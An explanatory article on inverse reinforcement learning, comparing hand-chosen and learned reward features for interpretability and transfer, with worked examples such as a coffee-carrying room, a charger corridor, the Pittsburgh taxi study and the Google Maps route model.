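# Hand-Made and Learned Reward Features in Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Interpretability and Transfer to New Environments

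## What are reward features in inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer what the agent was trying to achieve. The result is a reward function, which gives every situation a score. It usually computes the score from a short list of measurements called features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the speed of a car. A designer can write the formula for each feature by hand, or a neural network can learn the formulas from data. This choice affects how much a person can understand from the reward function and whether it still makes sense in environments where nobody recorded any behaviour.

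### From behaviour to reward

In a simple example, a person carries a cup of coffee across a room where a laptop lies open on a table and the floor is divided into square cells. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which here means the cell the person occupies and the positions of the furniture and the laptop. An *action* is something the person can choose to do in a state, such as step north. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. A step north nearly always moves the person one cell north on a dry floor, but it may move them somewhere else on a wet one. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each state.

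A *reward function* r gives each state a number (or each pair of state and action), and the agent tries to make the total large. Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so that with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. The *value* of a policy π is the expected discounted total,

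V(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ],

where the expectation averages over the chance in the dynamics and in the policy itself. States, actions, dynamics, discount factor and reward together make up a Markov decision process. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the policy with the highest value.

Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define IRL as the task of finding the reward that best explains a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in a Markov decision process whose reward is unknown. The classical methods also assume that the learner knows the dynamics.

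A program that infers an expert's reward may handle new situations better than one that copies the expert's recorded actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must learn to cross a city quickly using an expert's routes. A program that copies actions may learn to turn right at one particular intersection, but it can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. A program that has inferred the expert's preference for fast routes can plan a new one. The expert and the robot may also have different bodies, so the best policy for one may not be the best for the other. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They presented this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning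 as a whole, so it is an assumption to test rather than a finding.

Behaviour shows only which option the agent preferred, and very different rewards can produce the same preference. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every policy equally good. Doubling a reward, or applying potential shaping (an adjustment that leaves the best behaviour in one environment unchanged), gives another reward that fits as well as the original.

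Ng and Russell introduced the IRL problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and treated this degeneracy as the key issue. It is still an issue in recent work, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adds constraints and a selection rule partly to exclude constant rewards, which cannot distinguish the demonstrators' behaviour from worse behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe IRL algorithms as different principles for choosing one reward from the many that fit.

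### Features and the linear reward

A feature is a number computed from a state, or from a state and an action. Write φ(s) for the list of all the features of state s. The commonest form of reward is a weighted sum of them,

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

in which each weight w states how much one unit of its feature is worth. For highway driving, Abbeel and Ng suggest features such as whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. They remark that they can drive competently and still could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. That is the division of labour behind the linear reward: the designer lists what might matter, and the demonstrations settle how much each item matters.

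Features also reduce the amount of demonstration data needed. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square regions and gave each region a feature that equals 1 inside it and 0 outside. The linear reward then needs only 64 numbers, instead of the 16,384 needed to score every cell separately, and a demonstration that visits any cell provides information about its whole region.

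The same reasoning applies to whole policies. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the expected discounted totals of its features,

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ].

Substituting the linear reward into the formula for value and taking the fixed weights outside the sum gives V(π) = w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng built their algorithm on this fact. It finds weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is small. If the final policy's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value under the true reward is also within ε of the expert's, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features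 with weights of bounded size.

The guarantee is strong, but it does not cover transfer. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the expert's weights, because it only has to match the expert's totals. In a new environment, nobody has recorded those totals, so the agent must rely on the learned weights, and the guarantee does not ensure that these match the expert's.

### Maximum entropy IRL

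Matching totals has two more weaknesses. Many different policies can have the same totals, and real demonstrators make mistakes, so that no sensible reward may make their behaviour strictly the best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both by modelling the probability of each whole route. Among all the probability distributions over routes whose average feature totals equal the demonstrated ones, they chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to no preference beyond what the totals require. When the dynamics involve no chance, that distribution has a simple form. If f(ζ) stands for the feature totals of a route ζ, then

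P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all routes and makes the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by the same factor (about 2.7). A demonstrator who sometimes takes a slightly worse route no longer breaks the model.

Learning means finding the weights that make the demonstrated routes most probable. For one demonstrated route the logarithm of the probability is w·f(demonstrated) − log Z. The slope of log Z with respect to the weights is the average of the feature totals under the model's own probabilities, so the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is

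demonstrated feature totals − expected feature totals.

A feature's weight goes down if the model's routes contain more of that feature than the person's did, and up if they contain less.

In the room with the laptop, the person can take one of three routes. The two features of a route are its number of steps and the number of cells it crosses near the laptop. Route A has totals (4, 2), B has (6, 0) and C has (8, 0). The person takes B. This example omits discounting because the routes are short.

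| Stage | Weights (steps, laptop cells) | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0, −0.67) |
| After one step of size 1 | (0, −0.67) | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 | (−0.65, −0.23) |
| After two steps | (−0.65, −0.90) | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.14 | (0.36, −0.65) |

With zero weights, the model's expected route length is 6 steps, the same as the person's, but it expects two thirds of a laptop cell where the person crossed none. The first update therefore changes only the laptop weight. This makes A unlikely but leaves B and C equally likely, since neither goes near the laptop. The expected number of steps is now about 6.65, more than the person's 6, so the next gradient adds a penalty on steps. The program thus learns first to avoid the laptop and then to prefer short routes. The second update overshoots a little because the penalty on steps favours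 A, the shortest route, and raises its probability back to 0.32. The following gradient therefore mainly increases the penalty on the laptop again. The probability of B rises throughout.

With a single demonstration, the process never quite finishes. Any mixture that includes A or C has different totals from B, so the totals match only when B has probability one, which would require the weights to grow without limit. Varied demonstrations or a penalty on large weights prevent this in practice. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimiser that similarly restrains the weights.

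The example also shows the ambiguity. B is the best route whenever the weight on steps is negative and the weight on laptop cells is more negative. Weights of (−1, −2) and (−1, −10) both meet this condition, so we can't distinguish them from one person's walk across one room.

Real problems have too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected feature totals in two passes. A backward pass, from the end of the route to the start, gives the probability of each action in each state. A forward pass uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over the states gives the expected totals. They assign probability to whole routes because assigning it one turn at a time can favour one route over others that are equally good. If three routes are equally good and two share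 their first street, a model that divides probability equally at each turn gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

The 2008 version suits deterministic environments. Rawat and Rust explain that when outcomes are partly random, the entropy of whole trajectories also includes the environment's randomness, which biases the model towards risky behaviour. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a 2010 revision, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. Its gradient is still the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected ones.

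Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They modeled the road network as more than 300,000 states, each a road segment, and used GPS records of about 13,000 trips by 25 drivers. They described each route by 22 totals: the miles it covered on each class of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of each kind of turn. After dropping trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403. Given the start and the destination, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The gain is moderate, but the researchers could also convert the learned weights into seconds of driving, so any driver could understand how heavily the model penalized a hard left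 turn or a mile of local road.

### Two ways for an environment to change

The taxi weights applied to trips with new destinations on the same roads. Researchers usually hope for broader transfer, which takes two forms that require different properties of the reward.

A *change of layout* puts the same kinds of objects in different places, creating states that were not in the demonstrations. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested driving policies on a different stretch of highway from the one used for training. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, describe a four-legged robot whose footstep planner carries over to different terrains because it optimises a cost recovered from expert demonstrations. Whether a learned reward still works in a new layout depends on its features.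 A table with one score per state has no entry for a new state, and a feature that marks one region of one grid has the same limitation. A feature such as "cells near a laptop" can be counted in any room that has a laptop.

A *change of dynamics* keeps the states but alters what actions do. For example, the floor may become wet, or, in an experiment that Rawat and Rust recount, a simulated four-legged ant has to move with two of its legs disabled. Every feature can still be computed and has the same value in each state as before. But the weights, or whatever else turns features into reward, may transfer badly, since part of the recovered reward may have fitted the demonstrations only under the old dynamics.

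Many practical transfers combine the two. A robot that learns from a human driver in one city and then drives in another has a different body from the driver and faces different streets. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that transfer is trivial to guarantee when only the distribution of starting states changes. It also finds that, under the standard models of how behaviour arises from reward, transfer to arbitrary dynamics is impossible to guarantee.

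### Measuring the loss after transfer

To transfer a reward is to optimise it in a new environment and get behaviour that is good by the true reward. The usual measure of success is the *expected value difference*. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward in the new environment, and let π̂ be the policy that results from optimising the learned reward there. Then

expected value difference = V_true(π*) − V_true(π̂).

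Both values use the true reward. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the best. Arora and Doshi call much the same quantity "inverse learning error", and *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "target policy regret" for the loss in the new environment.

Suppose the person in the room has weights (−1, −10) and a program has learned (−1, −2). In the original room, route B scores highest under both sets of weights, so the expected value difference is zero. After the furniture is moved, only two routes remain: D, with 4 steps and 2 laptop cells, and E, with 14 steps and no laptop cells. Under the learned weights, D scores −8 and E scores −14, so the program sends a robot past the laptop. Under the true weights, D scores −24 and E scores −14. The expected value difference is now 10, which no test in the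 first room would have revealed.

Arora and Doshi give good reasons not to compare the two rewards number by number, although that would be simpler. Rewards that differ greatly in scale can produce identical behaviour, and rewards that differ in only a few states can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is also misleading, since a single wrong action at a crucial moment may ruin the task. The expected value difference avoids these problems, but calculating it requires knowing the true reward. Experimenters know it in a simulation because they wrote it, but Ziebart and colleagues studied real taxi drivers, whose true reward nobody knew, and had to predict the drivers' routes instead. The expected value difference also depends on the scale of the true reward, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

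### What "interpretable" can mean

Researchers use "interpretable" for several abilities that a reward might give a person, and a reward that gives one of them does not necessarily give the others.

A person may be able to *read the parts* of the reward. The 22 weights of the taxi model are readable in this sense. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other forms of reward with the same aim, including a binary tree whose branches test the state and action and whose leaves hold rewards. By contrast, the Google Maps route-choice model, which Rawat and Rust describe as the largest published application of IRL, has 360 million parameters, too many for a person to read one by one. A reward can also be hard to read when each feature is easy to understand, because it can combine the features in complicated ways. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu and Praturu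 (2026) modelled how people walk among the exhibits in a museum room, using the distance to each exhibit as a feature. They found that the reward depended partly on conjunctions of distances, which a list of separate weights cannot express.

A person may be able to *predict the behaviour* that the reward produces. Anyone can read the weights (−1, −2), but the robot's behaviour also depends on the room. A robot with those weights will carry coffee past the laptop if avoiding two laptop cells takes more than four extra steps, and otherwise it will not. A person can work this out mentally with two features and a handful of routes, but 22 features and 300,000 road segments require a planning program, even if the weights are readable.

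A person may also be able to *find and correct errors* in a reward. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) object to black-box rewards partly because they are hard to debug, and produce rewards as code that a programmer can inspect and verify. *IR³* (2026) has a similar purpose but starts from a neural network. It reconstructs the objective that a language model has picked up in training and searches the reconstruction for the features behind unwanted behaviour, so that engineers can target them for repair. Such a network could help engineers find faults even if nobody can ever read it line by line. The laptop weights, by contrast, are easy to read, but a reviewer has no reason to object to the −2 until somebody tries the reward in a room where the detour is long.

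## Why do most implementations start from features chosen by hand?

Researchers first wrote features by hand because early IRL problems otherwise had too many unknowns to solve, and some had infinitely many. Features also let researchers prove that a learned policy would perform well, and they reduced the computation needed. Readable weights later became another reason to write features by hand.

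### Fewer unknowns

Suppose the room with the laptop is a grid of 32 by 32 cells. A reward that scores each cell separately has 1,024 unknown numbers. A person who walks a shortest route between opposite corners visits 63 cells, so the walk reveals little about the other 961, except that the person did not go out of their way to reach them. If a designer instead believes that only the distances to the door, the table, the laptop and the nearest wall matter, the reward has just four unknown weights. Every visited cell provides evidence about all four weights, which together determine the score of every cell in the room.

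Ng and Russell set out the argument for this step in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They started with a finite set of states and an expert whose whole policy the learner knows. Let R be the list of rewards, P_E the table of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

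(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_E)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition means that no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states than the expert's action does. With four actions, the grid gives 3,072 such inequalities in 1,024 unknowns. All of them are linear, so linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, can find a solution. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell chose among the many solutions by maximising the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one. They also penalised large rewards, which pushes the reward of most states to zero.

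This approach fails when the state is continuous, like the position and speed of a car, because the list of rewards would be infinite. Ng and Russell therefore wrote the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, or features, which they called basis functions. The method still works because values add up in the same way as rewards. If Vᵢ is the value a policy would have if feature i were the whole reward, then the policy's actual value is w₁V₁ + … + wₖVₖ. The unknowns are now the k weights, and every inequality is still linear in them. When the learner has only recorded trajectories, it can estimate each Vᵢ by averaging the feature's discounted total over those trajectories.

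*Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) lists remedies for the two remaining difficulties. There is still an inequality for every state, so the program checks only a sample of states. There may also be no weights that make the expert optimal, so the program penalises violations of the inequalities instead of forbidding them. The second difficulty comes from using features, since four distances can represent very few of the rewards on the grid, while a table can represent any of them.

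Having fewer unknowns also reduces ambiguity. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknown rewards with the number of facts that behaviour can supply. On the grid, a complete policy has 3,072 free probabilities (three for each state, since the fourth follows from the others), but a reward for every pair of state and action has 4,096 entries, so even perfect knowledge of the behaviour could not determine them all. Four weights are far fewer than 3,072, although this does not guarantee a unique answer. *Basis for Intentions* (2022) gives ambiguity as the reason early researchers relied on hand-made features they already knew to be relevant. That prior knowledge is essential, because four irrelevant features would reduce the number of unknowns just as much.

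### A guarantee on the lost value

The guarantee that Abbeel and Ng proved also depends on features. Let π_E be the expert's policy and π̃ a learned policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. If the true reward is w·φ(s), then

|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π̃) − μ(π_E))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε.

The equality follows from V = w·μ. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The last inequality relies on Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, which implies that the length ‖w‖ is also at most 1. Without such a bound, a weight of 1,000 could turn a tiny mismatch in one feature into a large loss.

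In practice the learner has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from a finite number of demonstrations, m. Abbeel and Ng show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within ε of the expert's value if

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features. The proof starts from a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, on how far an average of m samples is likely to stray from its true value. The chance that at least one of k averages strays too far is at most k times as large, which puts k inside the logarithm. The other k appears because errors accumulate across features. If each of k estimates is off by the same amount, the whole vector is off by √k times that amount, so every estimate must be √k times as precise, and that takes k times as many samples.

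Suppose each feature lies between 0 and 1, the permitted loss is a tenth of the largest possible total, and δ is 0.05. The formula then gives about 4,100 demonstrations for 4 features, 100,000 for 64, and 2.2 million for 1,024. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a large environment needs no more demonstrations than a small one if the same features describe both.

These figures are sufficient in the worst case, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer demonstrations in their experiments. On their grid with 64 regions, 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. Their algorithm still came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than were needed by three methods that copied the expert's actions. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions carried any reward. Ziebart and colleagues add that the error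 bound for maximum entropy IRL depends only on the logarithm of the number of features, so a few unnecessary features require little extra data.

The guarantee weakens if the true reward is not linear in the features. Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the part that no choice of weights can reproduce. Abbeel and Ng state that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest absolute value of ρ. The constant follows from the definition of value. If |ρ(s)| never exceeds b, each policy's discounted total of ρ is at most b/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so the values of the two policies can differ by up to a further 2b/(1 − γ).

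For example, suppose that passing the laptop is bad only when the cup is full. The true reward is −1 in that case and 0 otherwise, and the two features record whether the person is near the laptop and whether the cup is full. Every weighted sum of these features, even with a constant added, is off by at least 0.25 in at least one of the four combinations. With γ = 0.99, the permitted extra loss is then 2 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 50, and since the worst possible total is −100, the guarantee is of little use. The designer can fix this by adding a third feature, "near the laptop with a full cup", but only if they think of it.

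Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every state and action, a linear reward could represent any reward function. But k, the number of features, would then be as large as the table of rewards that features were supposed to replace. They left nonlinear rewards and automatic feature construction as important problems for later work.

### Less computation

In most IRL algorithms, the step that takes the most computation is finding the behaviour that each guessed reward produces. Each round of policy iteration, one standard method, takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, or about a billion for 1,024 states.

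Rawat and Rust describe how known linear features let the analyst avoid most of this work, using a method that the economists Hotz and Miller published in 1993 for the equivalent problem in their field. The analyst first estimates from the data how often people choose each action in each state. Then, for each feature, the analyst solves a system of linear equations to get the feature's expected discounted total after every possible action, assuming that people keep choosing the same way. One more system gives a correction for the random part of their choices, so k features require k + 1 systems, and the grid with four distances requires five. The value of an action under any weights is then a weighted sum of the stored totals plus the stored correction, so the analyst can try thousands of sets of weights without solving any more systems.

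The shortcut makes the weights less accurate, since errors in the estimated choice frequencies carry over into them. Iterated versions of the method reduce that error by updating the frequencies and repeating the procedure. A network that revises its features during learning can't reuse the stored totals, because they were computed for the old features. This reason for using hand-made features is getting weaker, however. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that also avoids the repeated solving, runs up to a thousand times faster than earlier estimators, and allows neural-network rewards.

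The weights are also easier to find when the reward is linear in the features. In maximum entropy IRL with deterministic dynamics, the log probability of the demonstrations then has a single peak as a function of the weights, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill can't get stuck on a lower one. This isn't guaranteed when the reward is a neural network.

### Weights that a designer can read and reuse

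Abbeel and Ng tested whether learned weights make sense by demonstrating five styles of driving in a simulator, for two minutes each. Of their 15 features, five showed which lane the car was in or, if it had left the road, on which side, and ten showed the distance to the nearest car in its lane. For a considerate driver, the algorithm learned negative weights for collisions and for leaving the road, and a larger positive weight for the right lane than for the other lanes.

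Two of the reckless drivers were each in collision 6% of the time. One drove off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane. The other stayed in the middle lane, ignored all other cars, and crashed into those in its way. The learned weight on collisions was 0.108 for the first driver but only 0.009 for the second, whose weight on the middle lane was 0.813. The weights therefore distinguish a driver who wants to crash from one who doesn't care, which collision statistics alone would not do. But the theory guarantees nothing about individual weights, and Abbeel and Ng selected each policy by inspection after 30 rounds of the algorithm, so a person had already approved the driving that these weights produced.

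Hand-chosen features can be reused because a program can compute them wherever it has the right measurements. In later work with collaborators, Abbeel and Ng learned weights from a driver navigating one car park, then used them to plan routes through another, given only its map. The features described the curvature and smoothness of the path, its distance from obstacles and its alignment with the main directions of the car park. The designer had to make sure that "distance from obstacles" meant the same thing in both car parks, because the algorithm could not check this. For a four-legged robot, they used 25 features and about 20 labelled footsteps on a fairly simple training board, then planned paths across terrain that the robot had not seen.

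### The taxi study in detail

The Pittsburgh taxi study shows these advantages with real people and a real road network. Route choice suits IRL because speed alone explains it poorly. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion to the paper on maximum entropy IRL, cites an earlier study of 2,517 routes by 102 drivers, in which only 35% of the routes were the fastest available according to a commercial route planner.

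The 25 taxi drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience. Over about three months, their GPS devices logged more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving, with a reading every 6 to 10 seconds. Ziebart and colleagues matched the readings to the road map by simulating many vehicles and favouring those that best fitted the data. They split the result into trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough, and discarded about 30% of the trips. The road network had about 900,000 possible transitions between segments. Each destination defines a slightly different decision problem, but the researchers assumed that the same weights apply to all of them, so they could learn the weights from every trip together.

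The companion paper lists the features of a 5.6-mile sample route. It has 3.3 miles of highway, 2.0 of major streets and 0.3 of local streets, with one hard left turn and five soft right turns. The features count the same 5.6 miles again by speed (4.0 of them above 55 miles per hour) and a third time by number of lanes. Because every mile is counted in all three ways, adding a fixed amount to the weight of every road type and subtracting it from the weight of every speed class would leave the cost of every route unchanged. No single weight can therefore be interpreted on its own, and a reader who wants to know the cost of a mile of road must add its three weights.

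The researchers compared maximum entropy IRL with two earlier IRL methods and with a model that always picks the fastest route:

| Model | Average distance shared with the driver's route | Routes matching at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based IRL (cheapest route) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

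The choice of IRL algorithm mattered about as much as replacing travel time with learned weights. The worst IRL method beat the fastest-route model by 2.9 percentage points, and the best IRL method beat the worst by 3.5. Maximum entropy IRL also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, so routes made up of many short roads score worse.

Even a designer who consults experts ends up with the features for which data exist. For the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues asked the taxi drivers what influences their routes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the drivers rated accidents and construction highest (about 4.5 and 4.4), then time of day and sporting events (both about 4.3), and weather lowest (3.6). The researchers then added features for accidents, congestion and closures, using traffic reports collected every 15 minutes, and made separate copies of features for different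 times of day and for weekdays and weekends. They list no features for sporting events or weather.

They tested the context features by predicting 55,725 decisions at intersections when the destination was known. The model was right 91.0% of the time without these features and 93.2% with them. The best competing model, which predicted each turn from the roads just travelled, reached 86.2%. Another predicted turns from what earlier drivers heading for the same area had done. Its accuracy fell from 85.8% with one destination area to 59.3% when the map was divided into four million, because few earlier trips matched any given case. Road features avoid this problem because a trip to any destination provides evidence about left turns.

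On whole routes, the companion model shared 82.6% of the distance with the driver's route, compared with 78.8% in the first paper. That improvement can't be attributed to the context features alone, because the researchers also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20% and gave every road segment its own feature to account for influences they had not measured. The segment features may help on familiar streets, but their weights don't apply in another city.

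### How researchers choose features now

Descriptions of the field have changed little in a decade. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) observes that much earlier work relied on features fixed in advance. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) reports that many works still use manually designed features and that the literature on learning compact rewards automatically is limited. Both papers propose alternatives, so their authors had some reason to emphasise the gap, and neither gives a count. But the 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues, which does not propose an alternative, also begins its account of IRL by assuming a true reward that is linear in the features.

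Most implementations start from hand-chosen features partly because data remain scarce in most applications. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists the demand for data and interpretability among the main challenges for IRL. Arora and Doshi note that a neural-network reward needs no explicit features but usually has many more parameters, and so needs more demonstrations. The Google Maps model, for example, has 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips, according to Rawat and Rust. A laboratory with ten drivers could not collect that much data.

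Researchers seem to put less effort into justifying the features than into fitting the weights. In the general template for IRL algorithms in Arora and Doshi's survey, the features are part of the input. But Arora and Doshi warn that accuracy is sensitive to the features, which must cover every aspect of the expert's preferences and distinguish between those aspects. They cite a proof by Neu and Szepesvári that accuracy depends closely on how the designer scales the features, even when the features are correct.

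A recent robotics application shows how much can depend on the designer's list of features. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) describes a planner for small vehicles that travel in pairs. At each recorded instant, the planner generates candidate movements for the next three seconds, and the researchers treat the candidate closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice. They fitted the weights to 900 such choices by maximum entropy IRL and required every weight to be zero or positive, so the designer fixed the direction of each effect in advance. The fitted weights gave the driver's choice a typical probability of about 3.5%, compared with 2.3% when all features had equal weight and 0.8% by chance. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, equal weights achieve more than two thirds of the improvement over chance, so most of the gain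 came from how the designer defined and scaled the features, not from learning the weights. The comparison does not test the list itself, because both sets of weights used the same features.

Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, compared different lists of features. Song built four models to predict whether a driver on a German highway would cut into a tight gap in the next lane within three seconds. The first used basic measurements of the current situation, and the second added finer yes-or-no features and combinations of features. The third added recent averages and trends, and the fourth mixed learned features with simulations from a physical model of car-following. The best models were right more than 75% of the time. Up to 51% of the cut-ins they predicted happened (precision), and they predicted up to 49% of the cut-ins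 that happened (recall). A benchmark with a physics-based reward had a precision of 4.4%, but it was designed for lane changes in general, not cut-ins.

The finer features of the current moment gave the highest precision, and the features that describe recent history gave the highest recall. The choice of features therefore affected whether the model was more likely to brake for a car that stays in its lane or fail to brake for one that cuts in. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features, because the second model also treated the other driver as a strategic player. Still, Song tested the choice more directly than the taxi researchers, who compared results with and without one group of features, or the designers of the paired vehicles, who compared sets of weights. Three applications are too few to show how often researchers test their features. In all three, the test data came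 from the same setting as the training data, so none of these comparisons could show whether a feature that works on one road network fails on another.

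## What is lost when features are fixed for one environment?

A list of features that works well in one environment can fail in another for three reasons. A feature may refer to a particular place, such as "in cell 5", and lose its meaning when the objects move. The list may omit something that matters to the person. Or a feature may have had the same value throughout training, so the demonstrations could not determine its weight.

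### A charger that moves

Take a corridor of five cells, with cell 1 at the left end and cell 5 at the right. A robot starts in cell 3, and at each step it can move one cell or stay where it is. It earns 1 for every step it spends at a charger, which stands in cell 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to go right twice and stay there. The first reward arrives two steps ahead, so the value of this policy is

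0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 0.81 / 0.1 = 8.1.

One designer describes the corridor with five indicators, one per cell, each equal to 1 in its own cell and 0 elsewhere. Another uses a single feature, "at the charger". With weights of (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) on the indicators and 1 on the charger feature, the two rewards are equal in every cell. They therefore explain the robot's behaviour equally well, and no further demonstrations in this corridor could provide evidence for one over the other.

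If the charger is moved to cell 1, the indicator reward still gives cell 5 the highest score, so the robot goes right and earns nothing. Under the charger reward, it goes left and earns 8.1. The expected value difference is therefore 8.1 for the indicator reward and zero for the charger reward.

Including both kinds of feature does not solve the problem. In the original corridor, "in cell 5" and "at the charger" are always equal, so only the sum of their weights affects the fit. A penalty on squared weights, a common way to choose among equally good answers, splits the sum evenly. After the move, cells 1 and 5 have the same score, so the learned reward does not favor the charger. One demonstration in a corridor with the charger in a different cell would show which feature the reward should depend on.

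Even with the charger feature, the robot can fail in a new corridor if something that matters there never appeared in training. Suppose the new corridor has the charger in cell 1 and a wet floor in cell 2, while the training corridor was dry. The designer listed a feature "on a wet floor", but it was 0 in every training state. Its demonstrated and expected totals are both 0, so maximum entropy IRL never changes its weight. The weight stays at its initial value, usually zero, and the robot drives through the water as if it were harmless.

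Whether that is a mistake depends on the true penalty p for each step on the wet floor, which nobody fitted. The trip to the charger is worth 8.1 − 0.9p, where p is multiplied by 0.9 because the robot crosses the wet cell one step ahead. Staying in cell 3 is worth 0. The robot should therefore go if p is below 9 and stay if p is above 9, but the demonstrations contain no evidence about whether p is above or below 9.

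Both corridors change the layout. A change in dynamics adds another ambiguity, because rewards that fit the same behaviour can have different best policies in the new environment, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out.

### One parameter for every road

Indicators for particular places can still be useful because they can represent quirks that no general feature measures. The largest test of this is in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), which modelled the world's roads as 200 million states and learned rewards from trips people made with navigation switched on. Its general road features included predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and type.

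They compared three forms of reward: a weighted sum of the general attributes, a neural network that combines them, and a reward with a separate parameter for every stretch of road (an edge in the road graph). All three started from an existing baseline of predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties, such as those for U-turns and unpaved roads, and the learned rewards all use the same IRL algorithm. The table gives the share of trips in nine cities for which the highest-scoring route matched the traveller's route exactly. The parameter counts are for the whole world.

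| Reward | Parameters | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time only | – | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of general attributes | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on general attributes | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One parameter per road | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus one parameter per road | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

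For driving, the per-road parameters beat the weighted sum by 3.7 percentage points, while the neural network beat it by only 0.7. Information about individual roads therefore helped more than using a neural network to combine the general attributes. The advantage looks smaller on a more lenient measure, the overlap between the two routes, which rose from 69.7% to 71.0%.

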